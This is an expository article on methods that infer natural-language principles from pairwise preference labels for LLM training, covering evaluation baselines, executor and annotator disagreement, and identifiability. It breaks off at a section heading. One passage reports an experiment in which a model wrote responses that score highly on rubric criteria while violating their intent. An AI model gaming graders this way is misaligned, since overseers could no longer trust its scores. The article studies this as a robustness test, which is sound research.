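# Testing preference-explanation methods on synthetic data with known principles

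## What preference-explanation methods produce and what they claim

Preference-explanation methods take a set of choices between pairs of texts and produce a short list of criteria, in ordinary language, meant to explain those choices. Researchers built them for the data companies use to train and rank large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These data show which of two responses a person or program preferred, but not why. The resulting list might show that people favored polite answers, numbered lists, or answers that took a firm stand. A developer could then decide whether a model should learn those preferences.

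There is no record of the true reasons behind human choices, so nobody can check the criteria a method returns against them. Developers therefore also test their methods on synthetic data, where they made the choices themselves using a known rule. What such a test can prove depends on what the methods return and how readers interpret the result.

### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

Each record in a pairwise preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response was preferred. The labeler may be a paid worker, a volunteer, a program or a language model.

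Developers use these records for training in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the labeled pairs, without a separate reward model.

The same kind of data is also used to rank finished models. On the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors talk to two anonymous models at once and vote for the better one. In *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) compares this procedure to a blind taste test. Voters don't have to define a good answer, so the method works for tasks without an answer key, such as creative writing. For the same reason, the leaderboard shows which models people prefer but not why.

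The standard statistical account of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score $s$, and the probability that a labeler prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Suppose response A has a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. Then $e^{1.5}$ is about 4.48 and $e^{0.5}$ about 1.65, so A wins with probability 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%. To fit the model, a statistician looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. On a leaderboard, each language model has one score, while in RLHF the reward model computes a score for each response.

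A reward model's score of 1.5 may reflect a response's accuracy, courtesy or length, and the model can predict the next choice well while its user has no idea which of these it rewards. This matters because labelers have tastes that developers do not want to pass on. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people sometimes favor an assertive or grammatical answer over a true one. Most earlier work on such biases needed specially collected data or looked only at traits that a program can easily measure, such as length. A method that starts from existing labels, without a fixed list of biases to test, could find biases that nobody thought to look for.

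### Principles that a language model proposes

The name "Inverse Constitutional AI" refers to Constitutional AI, a training technique in which developers write down a set of principles, the constitution, and a language model judges responses by them. Findeis and colleagues run the process backwards: they start from the judgments and look for the constitution. They state the problem as one of compression:

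$$\arg\max_{c}\; \operatorname{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n.$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels, $c$ for a constitution of at most $n$ principles, and $p_M(c)$ for the labels a language model $M$ produces when following $c$. Agreement, also called reconstruction accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. Searching all possible constitutions is infeasible, so the algorithm approximates the best one in five steps.

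In the first step, the experimenters generate candidate rules by showing a language model one labeled pair at a time, telling it which response won, and asking why it thinks the annotator chose that response. The model replies with several rules of ten words or fewer, each beginning "Select the response that". By default they use two prompts, one of which steers the model toward bad traits, because they found it hard to get both good and bad traits from a single prompt.

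This yields many near-duplicates, such as a rule in favor of politeness and another in favor of a courteous tone. In the second step, an embedding model turns each candidate into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm (k-means) then sorts the vectors into groups. In the third step, the method keeps one candidate from each group at random and drops the rest. Findeis and colleagues warn that if the number of groups is set too low, a good principle may never reach the test.

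In the fourth step, which is the test, a language model reads a pair of responses without its label, together with several candidate principles. For each principle, it votes separately for the first response, the second, or "not applicable". The algorithm then counts how often each principle's votes match the real labels, how often they contradict them, and how often the principle does not apply.

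In the fifth step the algorithm discards principles that do not help and, by default, principles that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and returns the top $n$, usually five.

This ranking mixes how widely a principle applies with how reliably it holds. In the published figures for AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human choices, a rule favoring numbered lists applied to 12.2% of the pairs and matched the label on 73.4% of those, for a margin of about 37 more right votes than wrong ones. A rule favoring overly long responses applied to 80.4% of the pairs but matched the label on only 52.2% of those, for a margin of about 23. On 5,115 choices from Chatbot Arena, the length rule has the larger margin, about 705 votes to 572, although it is again less accurate. A principle's rank in the constitution is therefore a poor guide to how much the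 labelers cared about it.

The algorithm's accuracy depends mainly on testing and filtering the candidate principles. Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in AlpacaEval, so that the worse answer won, and ran the algorithm with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Using the resulting constitutions, the model reproduced 66.4% of the reversed labels on average. When they replaced testing and filtering with a random draw from the candidates, the figure fell to 40.8%, below the 50% expected by chance. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any single choice, so candidates must be tested against many other labels to find the useful ones.

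### Features learned from embeddings

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start with the responses alone instead of having a model guess the reason for each choice. An embedding model turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the experimenters subtract the vector of response B from that of response A. The result carries information about how the two texts differ in meaning, but a person cannot interpret any single number in it.

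To make each difference readable, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents the difference with a few features and learns to rebuild the original vector from them. In their standard setting, the network has 32 features but can use only about four per pair. This limit pushes each feature to represent a kind of difference that recurs across the dataset, such as the use of emojis. A feature's value is positive when A shows more of the trait, negative when B does, and zero when the trait does not separate them.

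Next, a language model looks at five pairs on which a feature has a very large value and writes a short description of what sets the two responses in each pair apart. It does this five times with different samples. For each description, a second model reads 300 other pairs and picks the response that fits the description better, or neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these picks and the feature's actual values. The experimenters keep the best description of each feature and drop any feature whose correlation is not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of features tested.

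On average across seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 features survived, compared with 4.9 when the experimenters replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, an older way of summarizing vectors. However, the mean fidelity was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. The descriptions loosely paraphrase the features, and Movva and colleagues advise users to treat them as a starting point and to read the underlying examples.

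The labels enter only in the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ on the pair, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ captures any bias toward the response in position A. The equation is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. If a response's score were a weighted sum of its traits, the difference between two scores would be the same weighted sum of the differences in traits, and the weights would show what the labelers rewarded. The length term keeps a general preference for long answers from being attributed to a feature.

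When the feature rises by one standard deviation, the odds that A wins are multiplied by $e^{\beta_j}$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices among responses written to reflect diverse values, Movva and colleagues estimated an average coefficient of −0.37 for narrative prose in place of a list. Since $e^{-0.37}$ is about 0.69, a one-standard-deviation increase in this feature lowers a response's chance of winning from 50% to 41%. They also convert coefficients into changes in the win rate. On LMArena, refusing to do what the user asked lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and using headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19.

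Separating responses from labels allows a distinction that Inverse Constitutional AI lacks. A *measurable preference* is a way in which the paired responses differ, so the data could reveal whether labelers prefer it. An *expressed preference* is a difference that predicts the label. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the dataset cannot show which values the labelers prefer.

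A trait may be missing from the results because of the responses people were shown, rather than because of what they prefer. For example, contributors to PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models, and the features found in that dataset concern tone and whether a response engages at all with a topic such as abortion. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately diverse responses, and the features concern content, such as the environment or social justice.

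Expressed preferences can also conflict between datasets that developers routinely mix. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, responses that complied with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. LMArena voters voted against refusals, often when the other response was toxic.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with the older Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets. They took each method's top ten findings per dataset and counted how many still predicted the labels after controlling for length and the other findings. Their method scored 43 out of 50 and Inverse Constitutional AI scored 28. This test suits their method, which already controls for length when it ranks its features, while Inverse Constitutional AI does not. When both methods' findings were included in a joint regression, 34 of theirs and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's were significant. Inverse Constitutional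 AI tended to return broad principles about directness or clarity, and it did not detect that Arena voters preferred unsafe answers.

Researchers have since applied the feature-based approach to other data. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses much the same procedure on choices that language models made as judges. The pipeline in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) sorts the data by topic and, within each topic, finds the concepts that the labels select for or against. It keeps only the effects that have the same direction in two separate halves of the data.

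### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Both methods involve the same three jobs, which *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) calls the discoverer, the annotator and the executor. The discoverer proposes principles from labeled pairs. The annotator applies one principle to a pair and votes for A, for B, or for "not applicable". The executor uses the whole constitution to predict a single label for a pair.

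Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Response A is "Seven minutes." Response B is a friendly paragraph followed by numbered steps. A discoverer has studied earlier choices and returned four principles: select the more concise response, the warmer one, the one with step-by-step instructions, and the one that cites a source. The annotator votes A on concision, B on warmth and instructions, and "not applicable" on sources. If the executor takes a majority vote, it predicts B. If it follows whichever applicable principle was most accurate on past pairs, and that principle is concision, it predicts A. An executor that is a language model with the four principles in its prompt might predict either, and no one could say how it weighed the principles.

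Clifford and colleagues measured how often predictions from the same constitution differ, using six language models and three datasets of human choices. Given the same principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, a language-model executor and a majority vote predicted the same label 73.4% of the time. When two different models served as annotators and agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they picked the same response in slightly less than three quarters of cases. A single model run twice picked the same response about 80% of the time, so part of the disagreement between models comes from differences in how they interpret the principle.

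In Inverse Constitutional AI, language models fill all three roles, and each role works with the wording of the principles. In the method of Movva and colleagues, the autoencoder and the model that writes the feature descriptions together act as discoverer, and the regression is the executor. Feature values mostly take the place of the annotator. The regression uses these values rather than the descriptions, so a feature can predict labels accurately even if its description is misleading. The fidelity check is the main guard against this. To compare preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues used a language model as annotator, because each autoencoder's features are specific to the dataset it was trained on.

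### Prediction, description and reasons

The principle "select the more concise response" in a constitution can be read in three ways. The *predictive* reading is that the principle helps an executor guess labels. The *descriptive* reading is that the more concise response tended to win in the data when responses differed in concision. The *causal* reading is that labelers chose responses because they were more concise.

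The PRISM paper reported that participants born in a certain region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, but it offered no concrete explanation. Findeis and colleagues generated constitutions from 30 pairs in which members of this group preferred Mistral-7b to another model. With these constitutions, GPT-4o reproduced 77.2% of the group's labels, compared with 58.3% with no constitution and 50.0% with constitutions generated from another group's choices. The principles in the first group's constitutions repeatedly favored concise answers.

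The predictive reading has only partial support here, since the same 30 pairs were used to build and test the constitutions. The descriptive reading is plausible for these pairs. The causal reading is a much stronger claim, because Mistral-7b's answers may also have differed from its rivals' in other ways that participants cared about, such as frankness.

A principle can also describe some choices accurately without being useful for predicting others. In AlpacaEval, the rule "assigns sole blame without context" applied to only 0.8% of the pairs, or about five. It matched the label in four of those five (80%) but is useless for predicting the other 643. A language model applying a vague principle such as "select the better answer", however, may predict choices very well because it has already learned what people tend to like.

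A preference explanation can accurately describe which responses labelers chose without giving their reasons. Movva and colleagues found that responses in Community Alignment that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, one of the strong effects in the dataset. After reading the examples, they interpreted this as labelers rejecting irrelevant content, because sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked. The labelers' politics also suggests that they weren't objecting to environmentalism itself, since 75% placed themselves in the center or on the left. A reward model fitted to the same labels could still learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including where a user wants to hear about it.

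Neither team claims that its explanations identify what caused annotators' choices. Findeis and colleagues write that "no causal relationship" between a constitution and the annotator's reasoning can be proven, and their software displays this warning whenever it produces a constitution. The disclaimer is in tension with the first step of their algorithm, which prompts a model for the annotator's motive, but the later steps measure only how well the principles agree with the labels. Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with choices but may not cause them, and that models can learn a feature whether or not it is causal.

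That last point is a good reason to settle for description in some settings. A developer who wants to predict what a model will learn from a dataset needs to know the dataset's regularities, whatever produced them. Movva and colleagues tested this on LMArena data. They took the 1,000 pairs on which the feature for refusing unsafe requests was strongest, reversed the labels, and trained a reward model on the result, without needing a theory of why voters had sided against refusals. The model's accuracy on the safety part of a standard test, where guessing gives 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other scores held steady.

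Other uses depend on the causal reading. Someone who says that a demographic group values brevity is making a claim about people, and Findeis and colleagues worry that a malicious user could choose whichever of several equally well-fitting explanations best supports a prejudice. Predicting how labelers would judge a new kind of response also requires knowing which traits influenced their earlier judgments, because traits that occurred together in the old responses may not do so in the new ones.

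### Why human labels cannot settle the matter

Movva and colleagues checked the method against 5,000 of the explanations that labelers wrote for some of their choices in Community Alignment. A language model judged whether each explanation matched any of the four features active on the pair. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, and for 33.3% when the researchers substituted four inactive features. The gap is far too large to be chance, and it counts in favor of the method. But the model still matched a third of explanations to features that did not distinguish the two responses, so the matching was lenient. The explanations are also weak evidence, because they are often a single hasty sentence and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are poor at reporting what influenced their choices.

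Human labels are also noisy. Findeis puts the agreement between human annotators on AlpacaEval at 65.7%. People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days with their first answers hidden, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and participants could also answer "about the same", but a researcher can't tell from accuracy alone whether a constitution that reproduces 65% of such labels has captured nearly everything it could or missed an important principle. Cleaner labels would not be enough to settle this, because quite different constitutions can reproduce the same choices equally well.

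Findeis proposes human datasets in which labelers declare their own constitution, so that researchers can compare it with the one a method returns. This would be a better check than any now available, though labelers may not follow the rules they declare.

With an artificial labeler, the experimenter can choose the rule before creating any labels. She might take existing response pairs, mark the shorter response in each as the winner, and give the method the labeled pairs without the rule. Length is then the reason for every label. If the method returns a principle about directness, she knows it has found only a correlate of the rule, even if directness reproduces nearly all of the labels. Findeis and colleagues began their experiments with three small datasets of this kind, one of which rewarded a preference for cats over dogs.

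## Predicting labels without explaining them

Developers usually judge a constitution by how many labels an executor can reproduce with it. They can compute this score without knowing the true principles, so it works equally well on human and synthetic labels. But a language model can often guess which response people preferred without any constitution, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the principles are right.

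### Coverage, accuracy and reconstruction accuracy

Suppose a dataset has $N$ labeled pairs. Let $y_i$ be the preferred response in pair $i$, and let $v_i^P$ be the annotator's vote when it applies principle $P$ to that pair: A, B or "not applicable" (N/A). Clifford and colleagues define two scores for a single principle:

$$\text{coverage}(P) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[v_i^P \neq \text{N/A}], \qquad \text{accuracy}(P) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i^P = y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i^P \neq \text{N/A}]}.$$

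The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a principle applies to 50 of 200 pairs and matches the label on 35 of those 50, its coverage is 25% and its accuracy is 70%.

Reconstruction accuracy is a score for the whole constitution together with an executor $E$, which predicts one label $\hat{y}_i^{(E)}$ for every pair:

$$\text{RA}(E) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(E)} = y_i\big].$$

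A single principle's accuracy can be misleading when its coverage, the share of pairs it applies to, is low. On AlpacaEval, Clifford and colleagues used DeepSeek v3.1 to generate principles with Inverse Constitutional AI and selected 30 of them. The median principle was 100% accurate on the training pairs, but it applied to only about two of the 520 (0.4%). On the 128 test pairs, median coverage was zero and mean accuracy was 59.4%.

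### The argument from compression

There is a reasonable case for trusting reconstruction accuracy, because a few short principles can't store hundreds of separate labels. If an executor can use the principles to accurately predict labels that weren't used to write them, the labels must follow some regularity, which the principles seem to have captured. People trust a short scientific law that predicts new observations for much the same reason.

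However, one can conclude that the principles are right only by assuming that the score was measured on unseen pairs, that the accuracy comes from the constitution and not from the executor, and that wrong principles would predict the labels less accurately.

Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs it is measured on. Clifford and colleagues selected principles by how much they improved a majority vote on the training pairs. The vote then matched 69.5% of the training labels on average, but only 60.7% of the test labels. Some datasets are too small to split into training and test pairs. Findeis and colleagues generated personal constitutions from a Chatbot Arena user's 12 choices, and GPT-4o's accuracy on those same choices rose from 83.3% to 93.1%, a gain of about one label.

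### The no-constitution baseline

Suppose a language model reproduces 82% of the labels in a test set with a constitution and 80% without one. The constitution adds two percentage points. A different constitution that raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 70% adds 20 points, even though the final accuracy is lower.

Even the two-point gain may be due to chance. In a test set of 500 pairs, it amounts to ten labels. If the constitution corrected 40 predictions and made 30 correct ones wrong, the standard error of the net gain is about $\sqrt{40+30} \approx 8.4$ labels, so a gain of ten is weak evidence of improvement. If it corrected ten and made none wrong, the standard error is only about 3.2. Researchers should therefore compare the two sets of predictions pair by pair.

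Findeis and colleagues ran this kind of baseline on AlpacaEval with both the original labels and the reversed labels described earlier. GPT-4o wrote the constitutions, and the scores are averages over six runs, each with 65 unseen pairs.

| Labels | Executor | No constitution | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Original | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
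| Reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

On the original labels, GPT-4o did slightly worse with a constitution than without one. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model relied on a few compressed rules instead of a more nuanced sense of what people like. The principles might still describe the choices well, but the 68.5% figure is not evidence that they do.

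On the reversed labels, the constitution raised GPT-4o's accuracy by nearly 40 points, so it clearly conveyed something about the data, but that information may have been quite crude. Reversing GPT-4o's usual verdicts, with no constitution, matched 72.3% of the reversed labels. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few unwelcome principles can make a model adopt an "opposite persona", which then chooses the worse answer even where no principle applies. If so, part of the gain came from a general cue to choose the worse answer.

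The baseline also changed the instructions as well as removing the constitution. Its prompt asked GPT-4o to rank responses from a human perspective, while the main test's prompt told it to follow the constitution's rules and to choose at random if none applied. A cleaner comparison would change only the constitution. *RubricBench* (2026) does this with rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. It tests the same judges, the models that do the grading, with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with one written by people. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison part of its definition of a useful rubric, which should help a judge predict human preferences better than the same judge does without it.

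Even when the principles are planted, tests need a baseline that predicts the labels without any explanation. In one synthetic dataset from Findeis and colleagues, the labels favored truthful, helpful and polite answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 100% of them with no constitution and 92.2% with one, so a method that returned no principles would have scored 100%. In another dataset, the labels followed arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs, on which models were supposed to have no preference. On its 30 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 37.8% without a constitution and an off-the-shelf reward model scored 73.3%, so 50% was the wrong baseline even for this dataset.

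A constitution taken from other people's choices is a useful second control, because it shows whether the particular principles matter. In PRISM, Findeis and colleagues studied participants who disliked the model Llama-2-7b. GPT-4o matched 61.5% of this group's labels when given the group's own constitutions, 57.1% with none, and 37.9% with constitutions from a group that favored concise answers. The principles had a strong effect on GPT-4o's choices, even though the group's own constitutions raised agreement by only about four points.

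Some judges hardly respond to the criteria they are given. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B grade medical answers as pass or fail, then reversed the meaning of each criterion and had it grade them again. The verdict changed as it should have in only 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. Both Qwen2.5-7B and the model that wrote the reversed criteria are small, so the result may not hold for current systems. The GPT-4o results above show that a stronger model can follow principles it would normally reject. But stronger models also tend to predict ordinary human choices better without help, which raises the baseline.

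Rubrics matter more when they contain information the judge lacks. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) removed the answer key from a grading task but kept the questions and answers the same. Every judge's marks then moved further from the consensus reached with the full rubric. A principle such as "select the more helpful response" gives a model much less new information than an answer key does.

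### One constitution, several executors

Suppose three principles apply to a pair, and the annotator votes A under the first two and B under the third. On earlier pairs, the principles were 60%, 62% and 75% accurate, in that order. A majority vote predicts A, while a priority rule, which follows the most accurate applicable principle, predicts B.

A statistician might weight the votes instead. If the principles' errors are independent, the best weight for a principle with accuracy $a$ is $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The two votes for A then weigh 0.41 + 0.49 = 0.90 and the vote for B weighs 1.10, so the prediction is B. If the last principle were only 70% accurate, its vote would weigh 0.85 and the prediction would change to A, although the priority rule would still choose B. The constitution lists only the principles, so it is consistent with all of these answers.

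Clifford and colleagues measured how much this ambiguity matters on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They used six model stacks, each with a single language model as discoverer, annotator and LLM executor: DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, they selected 30 principles and compared five executors. Two of these, a decision tree and LightGBM (which adds up the outputs of many small trees), learned from the training pairs how to combine the votes.

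The experimenters also tested a refined version of Inverse Constitutional AI, which they call ICAI+. It tries each candidate principle on a small sample and discards the weak ones. If a principle's accuracy is mediocre, usually between 55% and 65%, the discoverer rewrites it using pairs that the principle labeled correctly and incorrectly. The table shows average reconstruction accuracy.

| Executor | Original principles, training pairs | Original principles, test pairs | Refined principles, test pairs |
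|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 66.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The 73.4% agreement reported earlier between the language model and the majority vote was measured on test pairs with the original principles. Since there are only two possible labels, exactly one executor is right whenever they disagree. Given the constitution, both executors were therefore right on only 49.3% of the pairs, the language model alone on 15.2%, the majority vote alone on 11.4%, and neither on 24.1%.

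The language model scored at least as well as the majority vote in all 18 combinations. The largest gap was on PRISM with GPT-5.4-nano, where the language model scored 69.3% and the majority vote scored 59.0% using the same principles. Clifford and colleagues attribute part of the language model's advantage to its own background preferences, which let it supply missing criteria and resolve conflicts.

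That explanation is plausible, but there are others. The language model might combine the principles more sensibly, for example by ignoring a bad one. It also had more information, because the published prompt templates show the user's request to the executor but give the annotator only the two texts. Running the same executors without a constitution would help to separate these explanations, but Clifford and colleagues report no such baseline. Their GPT-4o executor matched 64.1% of AlpacaEval labels with the original principles. GPT-4o matched 72.6% with no constitution in the earlier experiment by Findeis and colleagues, but the comparison is rough because that experiment used different test pairs and prompts.

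Refinement raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78.4% and reduced the difference in their accuracy from 3.8 points to 0.9. The majority vote now did better in seven of the 18 combinations. The language model gained only one point, well within the uncertainty, as one would expect if it had already been compensating for poor principles.

The accuracy of individual principles was also a poor guide to the accuracy of their majority vote. On AlpacaEval with DeepSeek, the refined principles averaged 55.4% accuracy on test pairs, down from 59.4% for the originals, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 61.7% to 75.0%. A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual principles if they make errors on different pairs.

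The decision tree's low score is partly explained by mathematics. A tree checks one vote at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. With 29 principles that always vote A or B, there are $2^{29}$ possible sets of votes, and A wins the majority in half of them, or $2^{28}$. A leaf can predict A without error only if the path to it includes at least 15 votes for A. That leaves at most 14 votes unchecked, so each leaf covers at most $2^{14}$ sets. An exact tree therefore needs at least $2^{28}/2^{14} = 16{,}384$ leaves, while a priority rule needs only 59. A tree small enough to read will tend to follow a few principles in order, even if the labelers weighed many considerations together.

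### One principle, several annotators

The majority vote makes the rule for combining principles explicit, but the result still depends on how a model interprets each principle. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models apply them. Two different models agreed on 72.2% of votes for the original principles, compared with 80.5% for one model run twice. Refining the principles raised agreement between different models only to 73.0%, a figure that is mistakenly reported in the paper's introduction as the result for the original principles.

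An agreement rate of 72% is weak, since two models voting at random would agree half the time. Agreement also varied by model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek agreed on 79.9% of votes, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-nano agreed on 65.4%.

A constitution can lose much of its effect when another model uses it. Findeis and colleagues gave three models a constitution that GPT-4o had written for the reversed AlpacaEval labels. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 44 points, Claude 3 Opus's by 35 and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. All three models could use the constitution, but the GPT-4o score alone would have overstated how much it helped the other two.

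Clearer wording can't remove all of these differences. One rubric in *Judging the Judges* (2026) required a response to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. GPT-4o-mini still gave a high rating to a response that argued the opposite. The requirement was explicit, so the problem was how strictly the judge enforced it.

Agreement between models also does not show that they interpret a principle as people would. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models grade news summaries and then rewrote the rubric clauses on which the models disagreed most. Agreement between the models rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had little effect, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. But the models' agreement with human experts did not detectably change.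 On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim set in advance.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong principles

A constitution may clearly improve predictions on unseen pairs, with several executors, even though its principles are only correlates of the real ones, because different rules can fit the same choices. The overall score also does not show which of the constitution's principles are responsible for that score.

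One remedy is to measure each principle's contribution. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) measures this alongside coverage and accuracy, and defines it as a criterion's marginal effect on the accuracy of the full set. A natural way to calculate contribution is to remove the principle and see how far accuracy falls, but this works badly when principles overlap. If a constitution favors both "polite" and "courteous" responses, removing either may not change accuracy, even though removing both would lower it a lot.

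A principle can also predict ordinary choices while failing to capture what people wanted. Roy and colleagues discarded criteria that did not reliably favor the response people had chosen, which raised judges' accuracy on unseen pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%. In a separate test, a model tried to write responses that would score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. It succeeded in 46.4% of attempts. After the experimenters rewrote the criteria to resist such attacks, it succeeded in 36.0%, and agreement between judges barely changed. Tests on ordinary responses would not reveal this weakness, because few of them are written to exploit a criterion.

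Movva and colleagues' method avoids one of these problems because its executor is a regression with no built-in assumptions about good answers. They measured its predictions with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair in which A won gets a higher predicted chance of A winning than a randomly chosen pair in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The sparse features averaged 0.672 across seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B.

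The features thus achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance, with only about four active per pair. They also achieved 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings, which implies that the embeddings had an AUC of roughly 0.70. Most of the shortfall relative to the reward model therefore arose because the embeddings predicted less well, rather than because the autoencoder reduced them to 32 features.

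This is good evidence that a few recurring differences account for much of what is predictable in the labels. It is weaker evidence for the written explanations, which the regression did not use. A direct test would fit the regression to the votes an annotator makes by applying those explanations to new pairs.

### Which baselines to report

The essential baseline is the same executor without a constitution, tested on the same unseen pairs with otherwise identical instructions. This baseline is especially important when the executor also generated the synthetic labels.

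It also helps to compare a constitution with one of the same length from another dataset and with a single obvious rule. In a large sample of Chatbot Arena choices, Findeis and colleagues found that the rule favoring overly long responses applied to 97.1% of pairs and matched the label on 57.1% of those. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote over 30 original principles averaged 57.2% on Chatbot Arena across the six models. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but those 30 principles may have predicted labels little better than length alone.

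Researchers should also report the score with at least one transparent executor, such as a majority vote, and one annotator from a different model family. If the score falls sharply, it depends on how a particular model reads and combines the principles.

Finally, interpreting a score requires a realistic ceiling. For human labels, a reward model trained on the same data gives a rough estimate of how much is predictable. For synthetic labels, the experimenter can estimate the ceiling by giving the executor the planted principles. If the executor reproduces 85% of the labels with the correct constitution, a discovered constitution that scores 83% is already close to the ceiling, even if every principle in it is wrong.

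## Which principles can be identified from choices

When two principles produce the same labels on a set of response pairs, no method can tell from those labels which one the labeler followed. A principle is *identifiable* if enough pairs could distinguish it from every rival. In a synthetic test, the experimenter knows which principle she planted, but it may still not be identifiable. If she requires methods to name a principle that the labels can't single out, whether a method passes will depend on luck.

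*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines when two rewards are indistinguishable in reward learning, where an algorithm infers a numerical reward from someone's behavior or comparisons. The paper treats a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward $R$ into data. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, even infinite data from that source cannot distinguish the two rewards. The same definition works for principles. For a fixed set of response pairs, let $f(P)$ be the distribution of labels that a labeler following principle $P$ would produce. Two principles $P$ and $Q$ are indistinguishable on those pairs if $f(P) = f(Q)$.

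### An example with sources and length

Suppose an experimenter generates labels that follow the rule "prefer the response that cites a source" in 95% of pairs. Exactly one response in each pair cites a source, and that response is also the longer one in 90% of pairs.

The planted rule matches 95% of the labels. The rival rule "prefer the longer response" is right when the longer response has the source and the label follows the planted rule, or when the shorter response has the source and the label is an error:

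$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86.$$

The source rule and the length rule make different predictions only on the 10% of pairs in which the shorter response cites the source. On those pairs, the source rule matches 95% of the labels and the length rule matches 5%, which accounts for the whole nine-point gap between them. The other pairs cannot help anyone choose between the two rules.

The planted rule is identifiable here, but a small dataset may not be enough to identify it. A set of 30 pairs, the size Findeis and colleagues used for their synthetic tests, contains about three discordant pairs on average, and about 18% of such sets contain at most one. Even if all three labels favor the source, a labeler who flipped a coin whenever source and length conflicted would produce the same labels one time in eight. With 1,000 pairs, about 100 would be discordant, and if all of those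 labels favored the source, coin flipping would no longer be a plausible explanation.

Annotator mistakes can hide the difference even in a large dataset. Suppose a program counts words perfectly, but a language model misjudges which response cites a source in a random 10% of pairs. The planted rule's measured accuracy then falls to 86%, the same as the length rule's, so a method that ranks principles by accuracy would have no basis for ranking the true one higher. A regression that includes both traits would not separate them either. When the model's source judgment and the word count favor different responses, each matches the label half the time, so the regression would give the two traits equal weight.

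If the sourced response were longer in every pair, both rules would score 95% no matter how many pairs the experimenter added, so the experimenter could no longer identify the planted rule from the choices.

### Why several explanations fit the same choices

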